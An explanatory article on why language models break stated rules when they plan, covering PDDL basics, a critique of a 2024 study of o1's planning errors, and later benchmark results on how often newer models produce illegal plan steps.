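# Why language models break physical and domain rules when they plan

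## What is a rule in a planning problem, and what does breaking one look like?

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. For most of the field's history, search algorithms did this, and they needed an exact description of the problem. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a user can describe the problem in ordinary sentences and the model writes out the steps.

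The steps in a language model's plan usually read well, but some are impossible. A model planning for a robot bartender may have the robot fill a glass while both its hands are full, even though the prompt says it needs a free hand to do so. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes such errors to training on natural language. Judging that explanation requires some vocabulary, most of which predates language models.

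### States, actions and plans

A state is a complete list of the facts that are true at one moment. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which one robot hand moves blocks around on a table, a state might contain the facts that block A is on the table, block B is on A, and the hand is empty. Anything absent from the list counts as false. Actions change the state. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand may take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

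Take the action of picking up a block. The hand may pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing lies on top of it (the block is "clear"), and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, which is no longer on the table and no longer counts as clear, and the hand is no longer empty. Planning researchers write the same thing in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, their standard formal notation since the late 1990s:

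```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?b) (clear ?b) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The symbol ?b stands for any block. A full PDDL description has two parts, which *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates with trucks and packages. The domain file defines the types of object, the possible facts about objects and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A classical planner, which is a search program with no language model, can use these two files to look for a plan. A validator can execute a finished plan against the formal rules and report the first illegal step.

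A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) define this mathematically in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. A planning task consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a function γ that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The function is partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs. An action a is applicable in state s when γ(s, a) has a value. A plan a₁, …, a_T is executable if each action a_t is applicable in the state before it, s_(t−1), and valid if it is executable and the last state s_T belongs to G.

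Under this definition, an illegal step has no next state, so the rest of the plan has nothing to act on. More broadly, a rule violation is a step that is taken while at least one of its preconditions is false, or that breaks another stated constraint, such as a spending limit.

### A plan that reads well and fails

Suppose there are three blocks. A and B are on the table, C is on top of A, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. In PDDL the task looks like this:

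```
(:init (on-table A) (on-table B) (on C A)
       (clear B) (clear C) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

Besides picking up, the hand has three actions. It can put a block that it holds down on the table, stack that block on a clear one, or unstack a clear block from the block beneath. Here is a plan in four steps:

1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

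The plan builds the tower from the bottom up, and its two stacking steps match the two facts in the goal. Tracing the state by hand shows where the plan fails.

| Step | Facts that must hold | Do they? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A and B on the table, C on A, B and C clear, hand empty |
| Pick up B | B on the table, B clear, hand empty | Yes | A on the table, C on A, C clear, hand holding B |
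| Stack B on C | hand holding B, C clear | Yes | A on the table, C on A, B on C, B clear, hand empty |
| Pick up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty | No: C is on A | None |

Checking only the goal would miss the error. A program that ignored the preconditions and applied only the effects of the last two steps would end with A on B and B on C, as the goal requires, but it would also still have C on A. The three blocks would rest on one another in a circle, with none on the table. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out more generally that a run can reach its goal after an illegal step, so a success rate based on final outcomes cannot show that a system followed the rules.

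A valid plan takes six steps: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. The failing plan consists of only the last four. None of those steps is wrong in itself, but "pick up A" is illegal while C is on top of A.

Language models have made this mistake. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the Blocksworld rules in PDDL, one solved example, and a new problem with four blocks. A was on B, D was on C, and the goal was to have C on A. GPT-4's plan was to unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, and stack C on A. The third step breaks the rules because D was still on C. GPT-4 used the same four verbs in the same order as the solved example, which was also the right order for the new problem, but it moved A out of the way instead of D.

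GPT-4 solved only 75 of 600 problems in that format. Models have since improved. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks in a much harder set than the strongest classical planner they ran. People also make this error. Valmeekam and colleagues asked 50 people to solve a blocks problem, and all 11 who failed had written plans that were impossible to execute.

### Illegal steps, missed goals and misread goals

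A plan can follow every rule and still fail. In the three-block problem, the hand could unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack it on B. Each step is legal and A ends up on B, as the goal requires, but B is still on the table and can't go onto C until the hand takes A off again. A model might also misread the goal as a tower with C at the top and build that tower without an illegal move.

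Wang and colleagues count these three failures separately, and their tests include examples of each. The bartender's action with no free hand is an illegal step. In another task, robots paint floor tiles and may not drive onto a painted one. The model o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, followed that rule but got stuck and reported that the pattern was impossible. In a third task, two balls were already in room 1, where the goal required them to be, but the same model misread the goal as room 2 and planned to carry them there.

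Illegal steps are the easiest of these to count because a validator can find them mechanically. When the final state lacks the goal facts, the validator's output doesn't show whether the model misread the goal or understood it and failed to reach it. Somebody has to infer that from the plan or the model's reasoning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues classify failures purely from validated steps. They have categories for precondition violations and unreached goals, but none for misread goals.

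Categories also differ from paper to paper. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models that plan with software tools, separates misunderstanding the goal from violating a constraint. But it classifies a step that needs data nobody has yet obtained as a logic error, while under the definitions above that step is a rule violation because its precondition is false. Two papers' percentages for "constraint violations" may therefore cover different kinds of errors.

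A single plan can both break a rule and miss its goal. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) re-examined GPT-4's Blocksworld plans with all preconditions removed, so that any step was allowed at any point. Many of the plans still missed the goal, so repairing the illegal step would not have been enough to fix them.

### Physical rules, conventions and unstated constraints

A domain rule is any condition that the planning problem imposes on steps, whether or not it applies in everyday life. Some domain rules restate physics, such as the rule that a gripper with room for one block cannot take a second. Others are conventions. For example, Blocksworld has one action for lifting a block off the table and another for lifting it off another block, although English uses "pick up" for both. The prompt in *TIDE* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents, requires the agent to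 use "unstack rather than pickup" for a block on another block.

That distinction has little to do with physics. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011), a work on deriving the effects of actions automatically, includes a version of Blocksworld without the on-table condition. The hand can then pick up any clear block from wherever it is, and the derived effects change to match. Even the ban on lifting a covered block is partly a convention, since a person can lift two stacked blocks by gripping the lower one. Wang and colleagues write of "physical constraints", but their test problems mix physical limits with conventions, such as the rule against driving over a painted tile, which a real robot could do.

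A validator treats physical rules and conventions alike. They may differ a good deal for a system that learned from text, because ordinary writing supports the physical rules but omits or contradicts many of the conventions. Researchers can remove that support by renaming the actions, facts or objects while leaving the rules unchanged. In one renamed version from Valmeekam and colleagues, the pick-up action becomes "attack", which is permitted on an object only when "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true. Every rule in this version looks arbitrary to a reader, but a classical planner solves it exactly as before.

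An unstated constraint is a condition that the prompt does not mention but the goal requires. A plan to post a parcel this evening fails if the post office has closed, even if the request didn't mention opening hours. The model has to think of the rule as well as obey it, so it may fail because it never considered the rule. Such failures are also harder to score. Valmeekam and colleagues observed that when prompts leave the rules out, human judges tend to give the benefit of the doubt to plans that sound plausible but could not be carried out.

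### Next-token prediction and the natural-language prior

Language models first learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the training text has no labels for true and false. It normally has no labels for legal and illegal actions either. Recipes, manuals and stories are full of sensible sequences of actions, but few include a step marked as impossible because another block was in the way.

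*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from this way of training that models should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount one of the results in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. GPT-4 is an old model and counting is not planning, but the example isolates the effect of the answer's probability.

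A natural-language prior is a model's tendency, learned from text, to favour some steps or answers before it applies the problem's rules. The term comes from statistics, where a prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence. This tendency can override an explicit instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a word and then lead strongly towards it, as "the capital of France is" leads towards "Paris". The more strongly the context favoured the forbidden word, the more often models wrote it.

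In the three-block example, this idea suggests that "pick up A" is the natural thing to write once B is on C, because the goal mentions A next and people building a tower lift the next block. To avoid the mistake, the model has to give more weight to the fact that C is on A, which appears only in the initial state, several lines earlier. Whether it does may depend on more than pretraining. OpenAI trained o1, for instance, with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering, so text prediction is only one influence on its plans.

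### The explanation as three claims

Wang and colleagues set out their explanation in a few sentences, which contain three claims:

1. Language models break the rules of a problem often because they learned from natural language: a forbidden step can still seem plausible as language, and the model adopts it.
2. These errors become more common as the rules grow in number or complexity.
3. Preventing them calls for validation methods that go beyond reasoning in natural language.

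The word "often" means that training on language is a frequent cause of illegal steps, but not necessarily the only one. A model that loses track of where the blocks are, for example, would break rules even if their wording had no influence on it.

Some of these claims could also be true while others are false. Problems with more rules tend to need longer plans, and longer plans have more places to go wrong, so errors could rise with the number of rules whatever their cause. An outside check might be useful even if training on text had nothing to do with the errors. And if a model could reliably find its own illegal steps by reviewing the plan in words, the case for checks beyond natural language would be weaker, even if training on text had caused those steps.

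## Where does the explanation come from, and what did its study show?

The explanation dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin compared o1-preview with the smaller o1-mini and with GPT-4, an older model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length before answering. Their remarks about natural language come from their definition of "Inability to Follow Problem Rules", one of their three failure types.

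Wang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and presented it at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The three models they tested are now obsolete, and newer ones solve far harder planning problems. The results still matter because they are the evidence offered with the explanation.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Wang and colleagues took much of their experiment from *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on seven planning domains with 20 tasks each. They reused six of those domains and the basic prompts. One researcher, Qiang Liu, worked on both papers.

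*LLM+P* also suggests that plausible language is part of the trouble. Its introduction says that training teaches language models to produce words that "might be plausible to a human", which is different from knowing what to say. But Liu and colleagues explain their results differently. Most of GPT-4's plans were impossible to execute, mainly because the model "lacks the ability to reason about preconditions". In Blocksworld, it could not keep track of which block was on which, or which were clear. That describes a failure to follow the changing state, which could happen whether or not the illegal step sounded natural.

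*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared three months earlier, had already sorted failed plans into those that violate a declared constraint and those that obey the constraints but miss the goal. Wang and colleagues also gave a cause for the violations.

### The counts

Each prompt described the rules and the problem in ordinary language and asked for an optimal plan. Besides Blocksworld, the domains were:

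- Grippers, in which robots with two grippers carry objects between rooms;
- Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern on a grid of tiles;
- Termes, in which a robot builds towers out of blocks and climbs on them;
- Barman, in which a two-handed robot mixes cocktails;
- Tyreworld, in which a robot replaces flat tyres.

Each domain had ten problems, and each failed plan received one of three labels, for breaking a rule, failing to reach the goal or misreading the goal. Each cell in the table below shows the number of plans that broke a rule, followed by the number of valid plans.

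| Domain | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grippers | 3 / 7 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 9 |
| Blocksworld | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 10 |
| Floortile | 9 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Termes | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Barman | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Tyreworld | 9 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 0 / 10 |
| All 60 problems | 47 / 12 | 41 / 16 | 23 / 29 |

Of the 123 plans that failed across the three models, 111 were labeled as breaking rules. o1-preview broke rules in about half as many plans as GPT-4, but the improvement varied by domain. It made no illegal moves in Tyreworld and Blocksworld, but did no better than GPT-4 in Termes and Barman. In Floortile it mostly obeyed the rules but solved none of the problems, because in seven of ten it failed to find a way to the goal.

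Ten problems per domain is a small sample. By the usual 95% confidence interval, a model that solves ten out of ten could still fail on up to 31% of similar problems. The difference between GPT-4's six illegal plans in Blocksworld and o1-mini's four could easily be chance, but the difference between 47 and 23 over the whole set is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the small dataset as their main limitation. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, a separate study of o1, used much larger benchmarks.

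The paper is also inconsistent in places. In Grippers, GPT-4 produced seven valid plans, yet the table lists eight that were valid but longer than necessary. According to the text, 20% of GPT-4's plans were optimal, which would leave five longer than necessary. The eight makes sense only if it includes the three plans that failed. This doesn't affect the rule-breaking counts. More surprisingly, the conclusion cites Barman as an example of o1-preview's better grasp of rules, although all ten of its Barman plans broke a rule.

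### The recorded errors

Wang and colleagues print several of the failed plans, so readers can examine whether everyday language could have suggested the illegal steps.

In the Barman problem, a robot must make three cocktails. In GPT-4's plan, the robot takes the shaker in its left hand and a shot glass in its right, cleans the glass, and then fills it from a dispenser. Filling requires a free hand, and the robot has none. In o1-mini's plan, the robot holds the glass in one hand and the dispenser in the other, fills the glass, and later adds a second ingredient to it. Wang and colleagues mark that last step as the error, because the fill action works only on an empty glass.

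Both of o1-mini's moves would be normal in a real bar. People hold a glass in one hand and a bottle in the other, and the English word "fill" can apply to a glass that already has something in it. So Barman is one of the better examples for the explanation.

This example also shows a problem with the labels. Wang and colleagues present it as showing the first error in o1-mini's plan, but the plan had already broken the free-hand rule five steps before the one they mark, when the robot first filled the glass. Their public repository still lists an automatic evaluation script as something to release, so they probably judged the plans by reading them. The plan is illegal either way, so the count stays the same. But anyone using the examples to work out why models break rules needs to know which step failed first, and a validator would have reported it.

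In Floortile, a robot can paint only the tile directly in front of it or behind it. "Paint down" means painting the neighbouring tile in the "down" direction on the grid, but o1-mini's plan treated it as painting the tile under the robot. The mistake fits the everyday meaning of the words well, since a painter working on a floor does paint downwards. But the wording of the prompt may also be at fault. A person who had never seen the domain might misread "paint down" in the same way, and a clearer name for the action might have prevented the error without any change to the model.

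The Termes problem calls for a tower five blocks high on the square next to the robot. A robot may place a block only on a neighbouring square, and only if that square is as high as the one it stands on. GPT-4's plan has the robot carry a block onto the target square and put it down where it is standing. Liu and colleagues had reported the same error a year earlier. o1-mini's plan keeps the robot on the ground beside the target and piles blocks onto it. Only the first placement is legal, because after it the target is one block higher than the robot's square.

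The robot has to stand four blocks up to place the fifth block, so it must first build a staircase. People naturally carry a block to its destination and pile blocks up from the ground. But a model could also fail here because it didn't work out that the robot needed a staircase, which is a failure of spatial planning and has little to do with language.

Tyreworld fits the explanation worst. GPT-4's plan jacks up each wheel hub before loosening the nut, but the domain requires the opposite order. o1-mini's plan loosens the nut at the right time but tightens it again before lowering the hub, which is also illegal. These rules come from real practice, because a wheel in the air can turn along with the wrench. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), the description of the tightening action says that the hub must be on the ground to do this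 "safely". Car manuals give the same order, so a prior learned from text should have helped the models here. The explanation could still hold if casual accounts of changing a tyre often leave out the early loosening, but supporting it would require some measure of which order is more common in text, and Wang and colleagues didn't provide one.

A Blocksworld plan by o1-mini could support either view. The goal included b2 on b5 and b5 on b6. At the start, b2 was already on b5, and b5 was on the table. After clearing some other blocks, the plan stacks b5 on b6, although the hand is empty and b2 is still on b5. The model may have drawn on ordinary experience, in which a person can lift two blocks together. Or it may have left b2 alone because that part of the goal was already met, and failed to account for the need to remove b2 and put it back.

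o1-preview also made the opposite mistake, by following a rule that didn't exist. In Grippers it planned as if robots could move only between rooms with adjacent numbers. In fact they can go from any room to any other. *HiAgent* (2024), a paper on memory in language-model agents, lists a single precondition for moving in this domain, which is that the robot is currently in a room. Wang and colleagues class the invented rule as a hallucination. The plan was still valid, only longer than necessary, so it does not appear among the rule violations. It is nevertheless good evidence that expectations from outside the problem can enter a plan, since consecutively numbered rooms usually are next to each other.

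### Language as the cause

None of this isolates the effect of the natural-language prior. The explanation appears in the definition of the error type, before the experiments, and the results sections repeat it as a comment on individual failures. Language models write fluent text, so almost any illegal step they produce will sound reasonable to a reader. A model that had only lost track of the state would therefore produce similar examples.

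Wang and colleagues suggest that the Termes failures may come from a limit in "state management", the model's ability to keep an accurate record of the situation as the plan proceeds. They don't try to separate this from the effect of language. A test that did so would have to keep the rules fixed and vary whether everyday usage favours the legal or the illegal step. If the language prior is responsible, violations should rise when usage favours the illegal step.

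The explanation also doesn't fully account for the difference between the models. GPT-4 and o1-preview both learned from natural language, yet GPT-4 broke the rules in 47 plans and o1-preview in 23. Training on text may incline models towards plausible illegal steps, but something else determines how often they take them. An obvious candidate is o1's training to reason before answering, though the two models may differ in other ways.

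Wang and colleagues came closest to testing language when they replaced the names of the actions and tools in Tyreworld with random symbols and left the rules unchanged. o1-preview's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. In the example they translate back into English, the plan undoes a nut without loosening it first. They also observed that o1 tried to give the symbols everyday meanings to solve the problem.

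This shows that o1-preview relied heavily on familiar words, but those words had been helping it. If they had been drawing the model towards illegal steps, replacing them with random strings should have reduced the errors. Instead, the model's score fell sharply from perfect. That is what one would expect in a domain whose rules match real practice, so a fairer test of the explanation would use a domain whose rules contradict everyday habits. Random strings may also be hard to work with because the model has to keep many unfamiliar names apart. Other researchers have run renaming experiments that address some of these problems.

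The explanation has nevertheless been repeated as a finding. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists the misinterpretation of "physical or logical constraints" among the challenges that the study identified. The study did find many broken constraints, but its authors only inferred that the models had misinterpreted them, rather than forgotten them or lost track of the state.

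### The number of rules and spatial complexity

Wang and colleagues observed that the size of the action space, or the number of different actions a domain offers, did not seem to matter much for o1. Spatial relationships and changes of state caused more trouble. This fits poorly with their claim that violations grow with the number of rules.

Counting the actions in each domain gives a rough check. *HiAgent* lists three for Grippers and four for Blocksworld. Wang and colleagues describe seven for Floortile, and the PDDL version of Termes printed in *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also has seven. Barman has 12, according to *From Classical to Hierarchical* (2021), a description of planning-competition domains. For Tyreworld, Wang and colleagues give a total of 11 but name 13.

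In that order, from Grippers to Tyreworld, GPT-4 broke rules in 3, 6, 9, 10, 10 and 9 plans out of ten, and o1-mini in 0, 4, 9, 10, 10 and 8. Both models' counts rise with the number of actions and then level off, as we would expect if the claim were true. o1-preview broke rules in 0, 0, 3, 10, 10 and 0 plans. It broke none in Tyreworld, the domain with the most actions, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues turned to spatial complexity.

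Spatial complexity doesn't explain everything either. It fits Termes, where the robot moves in three dimensions. But o1-preview broke Barman's rules every time, and Barman has no grid and no movement between places. Six domains are too few to isolate the cause, because they differ in many ways, including plan length and how familiar the task is. The number of actions is also only a rough measure of the number of rules, since one action can have several preconditions.

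Some of the clearest evidence comes from single domains, where failures can increase with problem size even though the rules stay the same. In Blocksworld, success fell as the number of blocks grew, and in Tyreworld, GPT-4 and o1-mini solved only the simplest problems. This is probably because a larger problem needs a longer plan and has more facts to keep track of. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra rules more directly by adding one-sentence constraints to existing benchmarks, which roughly halved performance.

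### Checks beyond natural language

The study does not test the validation methods it calls for, though its results give some support to checking in words. Wang and colleagues credit part of o1-preview's improvement to self-evaluation, in which the model reviews its steps while reasoning. In one Floortile problem, it was about to paint the wrong tile, reconsidered the rule and corrected itself. For future work, they suggest both better self-evaluation and "symbolic verification", which compares the proposed actions with a formal statement of the rules.

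These models had clear limits in evaluating their own plans. In an example from Yu and colleagues, o1 produced a Termes plan that broke the rules in the third and fourth steps, then judged the plan valid when asked to evaluate it. There was already some evidence that formal methods could help. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 solved none of the 20 Barman tasks by itself, but when it only translated each task into PDDL, a classical planner solved all of them. The planner needed a formal description of Barman's rules, which Liu and colleagues assumed a human expert would supply.

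## How often do recent models still break stated rules?

While all three models in Wang and colleagues' study failed every Floortile problem, the best recent models solve more Floortile tasks than the winners of the last planning competition did. But in results published in 2026, models still broke a stated rule in anywhere from about 0.3% to more than 50% of their plans, depending on the model and the task.

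### Competition problems in PDDL

The clearest evidence of progress comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who published their study in 2025 and revised it in 2026 to include newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners, and generated 45 new tasks in each, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the older PlanBench set.

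Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist, which included a reminder that every action must be applicable in the state where it is taken. The model had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

The table shows how many tasks the strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, and two of the language models solved. For the language models, the second number is the score after renaming, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

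| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic (a lift and its passengers) | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers (sampling on another planet) | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes on a grid) | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
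| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the planner Scorpion Maidu is small, given that each model had only one attempt. The results also varied widely between domains. Gemini was far ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, but it solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu.

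In Floortile, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 solved none of the 45 new tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 5. GPT-5 solved 10, as many as two of the three classical planners. Gemini 3 Pro solved 26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25, both more than Scorpion Maidu's 21.

These scores don't show how often models broke rules, because a task can also go unsolved when a plan misses the goal or the model produces no complete plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved, but Corrêa and colleagues don't report how many of those failures involved an illegal step, so the results show only that it broke a rule in at most 32% of tasks. The solved tasks are more informative, because a valid plan contains no illegal steps. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan with 1,729 steps for Miconic, although that domain, in which a lift carries passengers between floors, offers few ways to break a rule.

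The language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the classical planners to get these results. The planners run on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips.

### The same problems with meaningless names

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string. DeepSeek-R1 then solved 93 tasks instead of 157, a drop of 41%. The drop was 26% for GPT-5, 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random strings. The strongest models thus depend much less on familiar words than o1-preview did in Tyreworld, though a lower score alone doesn't show that familiar words cause illegal steps.

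Gemini 3.1 Pro compensated with much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks, and sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 tokens. In that reasoning, it often identified the original domain from its structure, for instance by inferring that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains.

Recognising a renamed domain could help a model recall a known strategy, so some of the scores under renaming may reflect memory. But this doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro held up so well, because its total fell by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). Its Transport score rose by four under renaming, so changes of that size in a single domain may be chance.

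### Small problems described in prose

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reported far more rule-breaking on much smaller problems. Their 50 tasks come from five domains. Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics are standard in planning research. The two new domains involve assigning internet traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in suitable beds. The models read a prose description of the situation and each action's requirements. A program then checked their actions against a PDDL version, which the models never saw.

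The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All four are weak by the standards of late 2026, and their developers did not train them to reason at length before answering. The choice was deliberate, because the study tested prompting strategies and agent designs that other researchers had proposed for models of this type.

In the "offline" runs, the model submitted a complete plan under one of six prompting strategies. The simplest asked directly for a plan, while others had the model think step by step, revise its draft or compare several possible continuations. In the "online" runs, agents of three designs took one action at a time and could ask for the current state at any time. An illegal action ended the run. Each model attempted each task once in every setup, for a total of 1,800 runs.

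Ten of the tasks had no solution. Of the other 40, the best offline setup, GPT-4o with step-by-step thinking, solved 31 (78%), and the best online setup, also with GPT-4o, solved 16 (40%). These figures are imprecise because there were so few tasks. The 95% intervals are 65% to 90% for the offline setup and 25% to 55% for the online one.

Illegal steps caused most of the failures. Depending on the prompting strategy, between 46% and 64% of offline plans for the solvable tasks contained an illegal step, and these plans made up 89% of offline failures. Plans that followed every rule but missed the goal were rare, at 9% or less. Online, illegal actions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of the failures.

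Models often failed even when a short plan would have worked. No setup solved more than half of the solvable hospital tasks, whose shortest solutions take at most 11 steps, although one setup solved all the solvable Logistics tasks, whose shortest solutions take up to 63. In the hospital domain, moving or discharging a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, so a plan has to allow for side effects that the goal doesn't mention.

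The agents did worse than the offline models even though only the agents could check the current state. They seldom did so. Only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh query, and in 58% of the runs where an agent acted at all, it never asked for the state. This can't fully explain the gap, because the offline models did better without any queries. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent in their environment can always match the offline result by gathering the task information, writing a complete plan and then carrying it out. They suspect that the agents instead committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each proposed action, made almost no difference.

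The models also rarely identified unsolvable tasks, doing so in only 32 of 360 runs. When online agents failed to identify one, about nine in ten runs ended with an illegal action.

### Forgotten rules and misapplied rules

A validator can show that a plan broke a rule, but not whether the model overlooked the rule or misapplied it. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. It contains 467 prose tasks, such as planning staff rosters, timetables and delivery routes, each with a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met every requirement in 63% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53%. But GPT-5.4's plans met 92% of their requirements on average, so many failed plans were mostly correct.

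Zhao and colleagues labeled each failed answer with one main error type, leaving out refusals and blank answers. The table shows the results for the two strongest models.

| Main error | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or assignment | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Omitted constraint | 15.1% | 19.9% |
| Lost track of the state | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Missing explanation | 4.6% | 7.7% |
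| Wrong format | 3.4% | 2.7% |

Omitted constraints accounted for 4% to 20% of failures across the 11 models analyzed. For GPT-5.4, that is at most about 6% of all tasks. Wrong calculations and assignments were by far the most common error for every model.

The 15% figure suggests that in most of GPT-5.4's failures, the model had taken the constraint into account and then made a mistake in working out the plan. That fits poorly with the idea that plausible language simply crowds out the rule, which should produce more omissions. More than 15% of the failed plans may still have broken a rule, because a wrong calculation can put a plan over budget and a wrong assignment can give one nurse two shifts at once.

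A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers against the checklists, so some of its verdicts may be wrong. Some tasks also ask for the best possible plan, so a plan that follows every rule still counts as a failure if a better one exists.

### The newest models

The newest models with results on tests of this kind are GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI. There seem to be no comparable results yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 74.5% on *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning agents for phones, and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9%, but those scores don't show how often either model broke a rule.

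Recent models now rarely break explicit rules in everyday problems. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) presents 1,000 problems in Bangla about matters such as clinic appointments, ferry journeys and relief distribution. About a quarter of the problems have no solution. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.7% of the problems correctly and recognised all but one of the impossible ones. GPT-4o and the other older models were very poor at recognising impossible problems.

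Masud and colleagues examined the model's 13 mistakes. Two plans broke a stated constraint. One scheduled an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the prompt required 45, and the other brought a team back at 20:50 when the deadline was 20:30. For the impossible problem it failed to recognize, the model offered a plan that was one taka over budget. The other ten answers broke no hard constraint. Six wrongly declared a problem impossible, three did not follow a tie-breaking rule, and one cost slightly more than necessary.

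All three violations are numerical slips, unlike GPT-4's plan to fill a glass with no free hand. Much smaller models still make gross errors. Masud and colleagues checked 50 wrong plans by Qwen3.5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and found that 49 broke a hard constraint. One route cost 3,700 taka against a limit of 2,100. Some plans used a date the model had copied from the prompt's formatting example.

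The newest models still fail on harder problems. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November 2026 on puzzles based on the video game Railbound. The model sees a picture of a board, adds pieces of track up to a set limit, and submits the complete layout. A simulator then moves all the railway cars at once, and they must reach the engine in the right order without derailing or colliding.

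On 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol's first layout worked 30.5% of the time. Given up to five attempts and pictures of what had gone wrong, it solved 59.5%. GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5% on the first attempt and 39.5% within five, and no other model solved more than 10%. On 1,000 puzzles of mixed difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 66.8% on the first attempt and 90.9% within five.

The strong and weak models broke different rules. Nearly half of the first answers from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B broke the building rules, for example by placing track on an occupied cell or exceeding the budget. GPT-6.1 Sol failed mostly because of how the cars affected one another, with 59% of its failed first layouts leading to a collision, a wrong order of arrival or a car in the wrong engine. A model can check a building rule by looking at one piece of track or adding up the pieces, but to avoid a collision it has to work out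 where every car will be at each moment.

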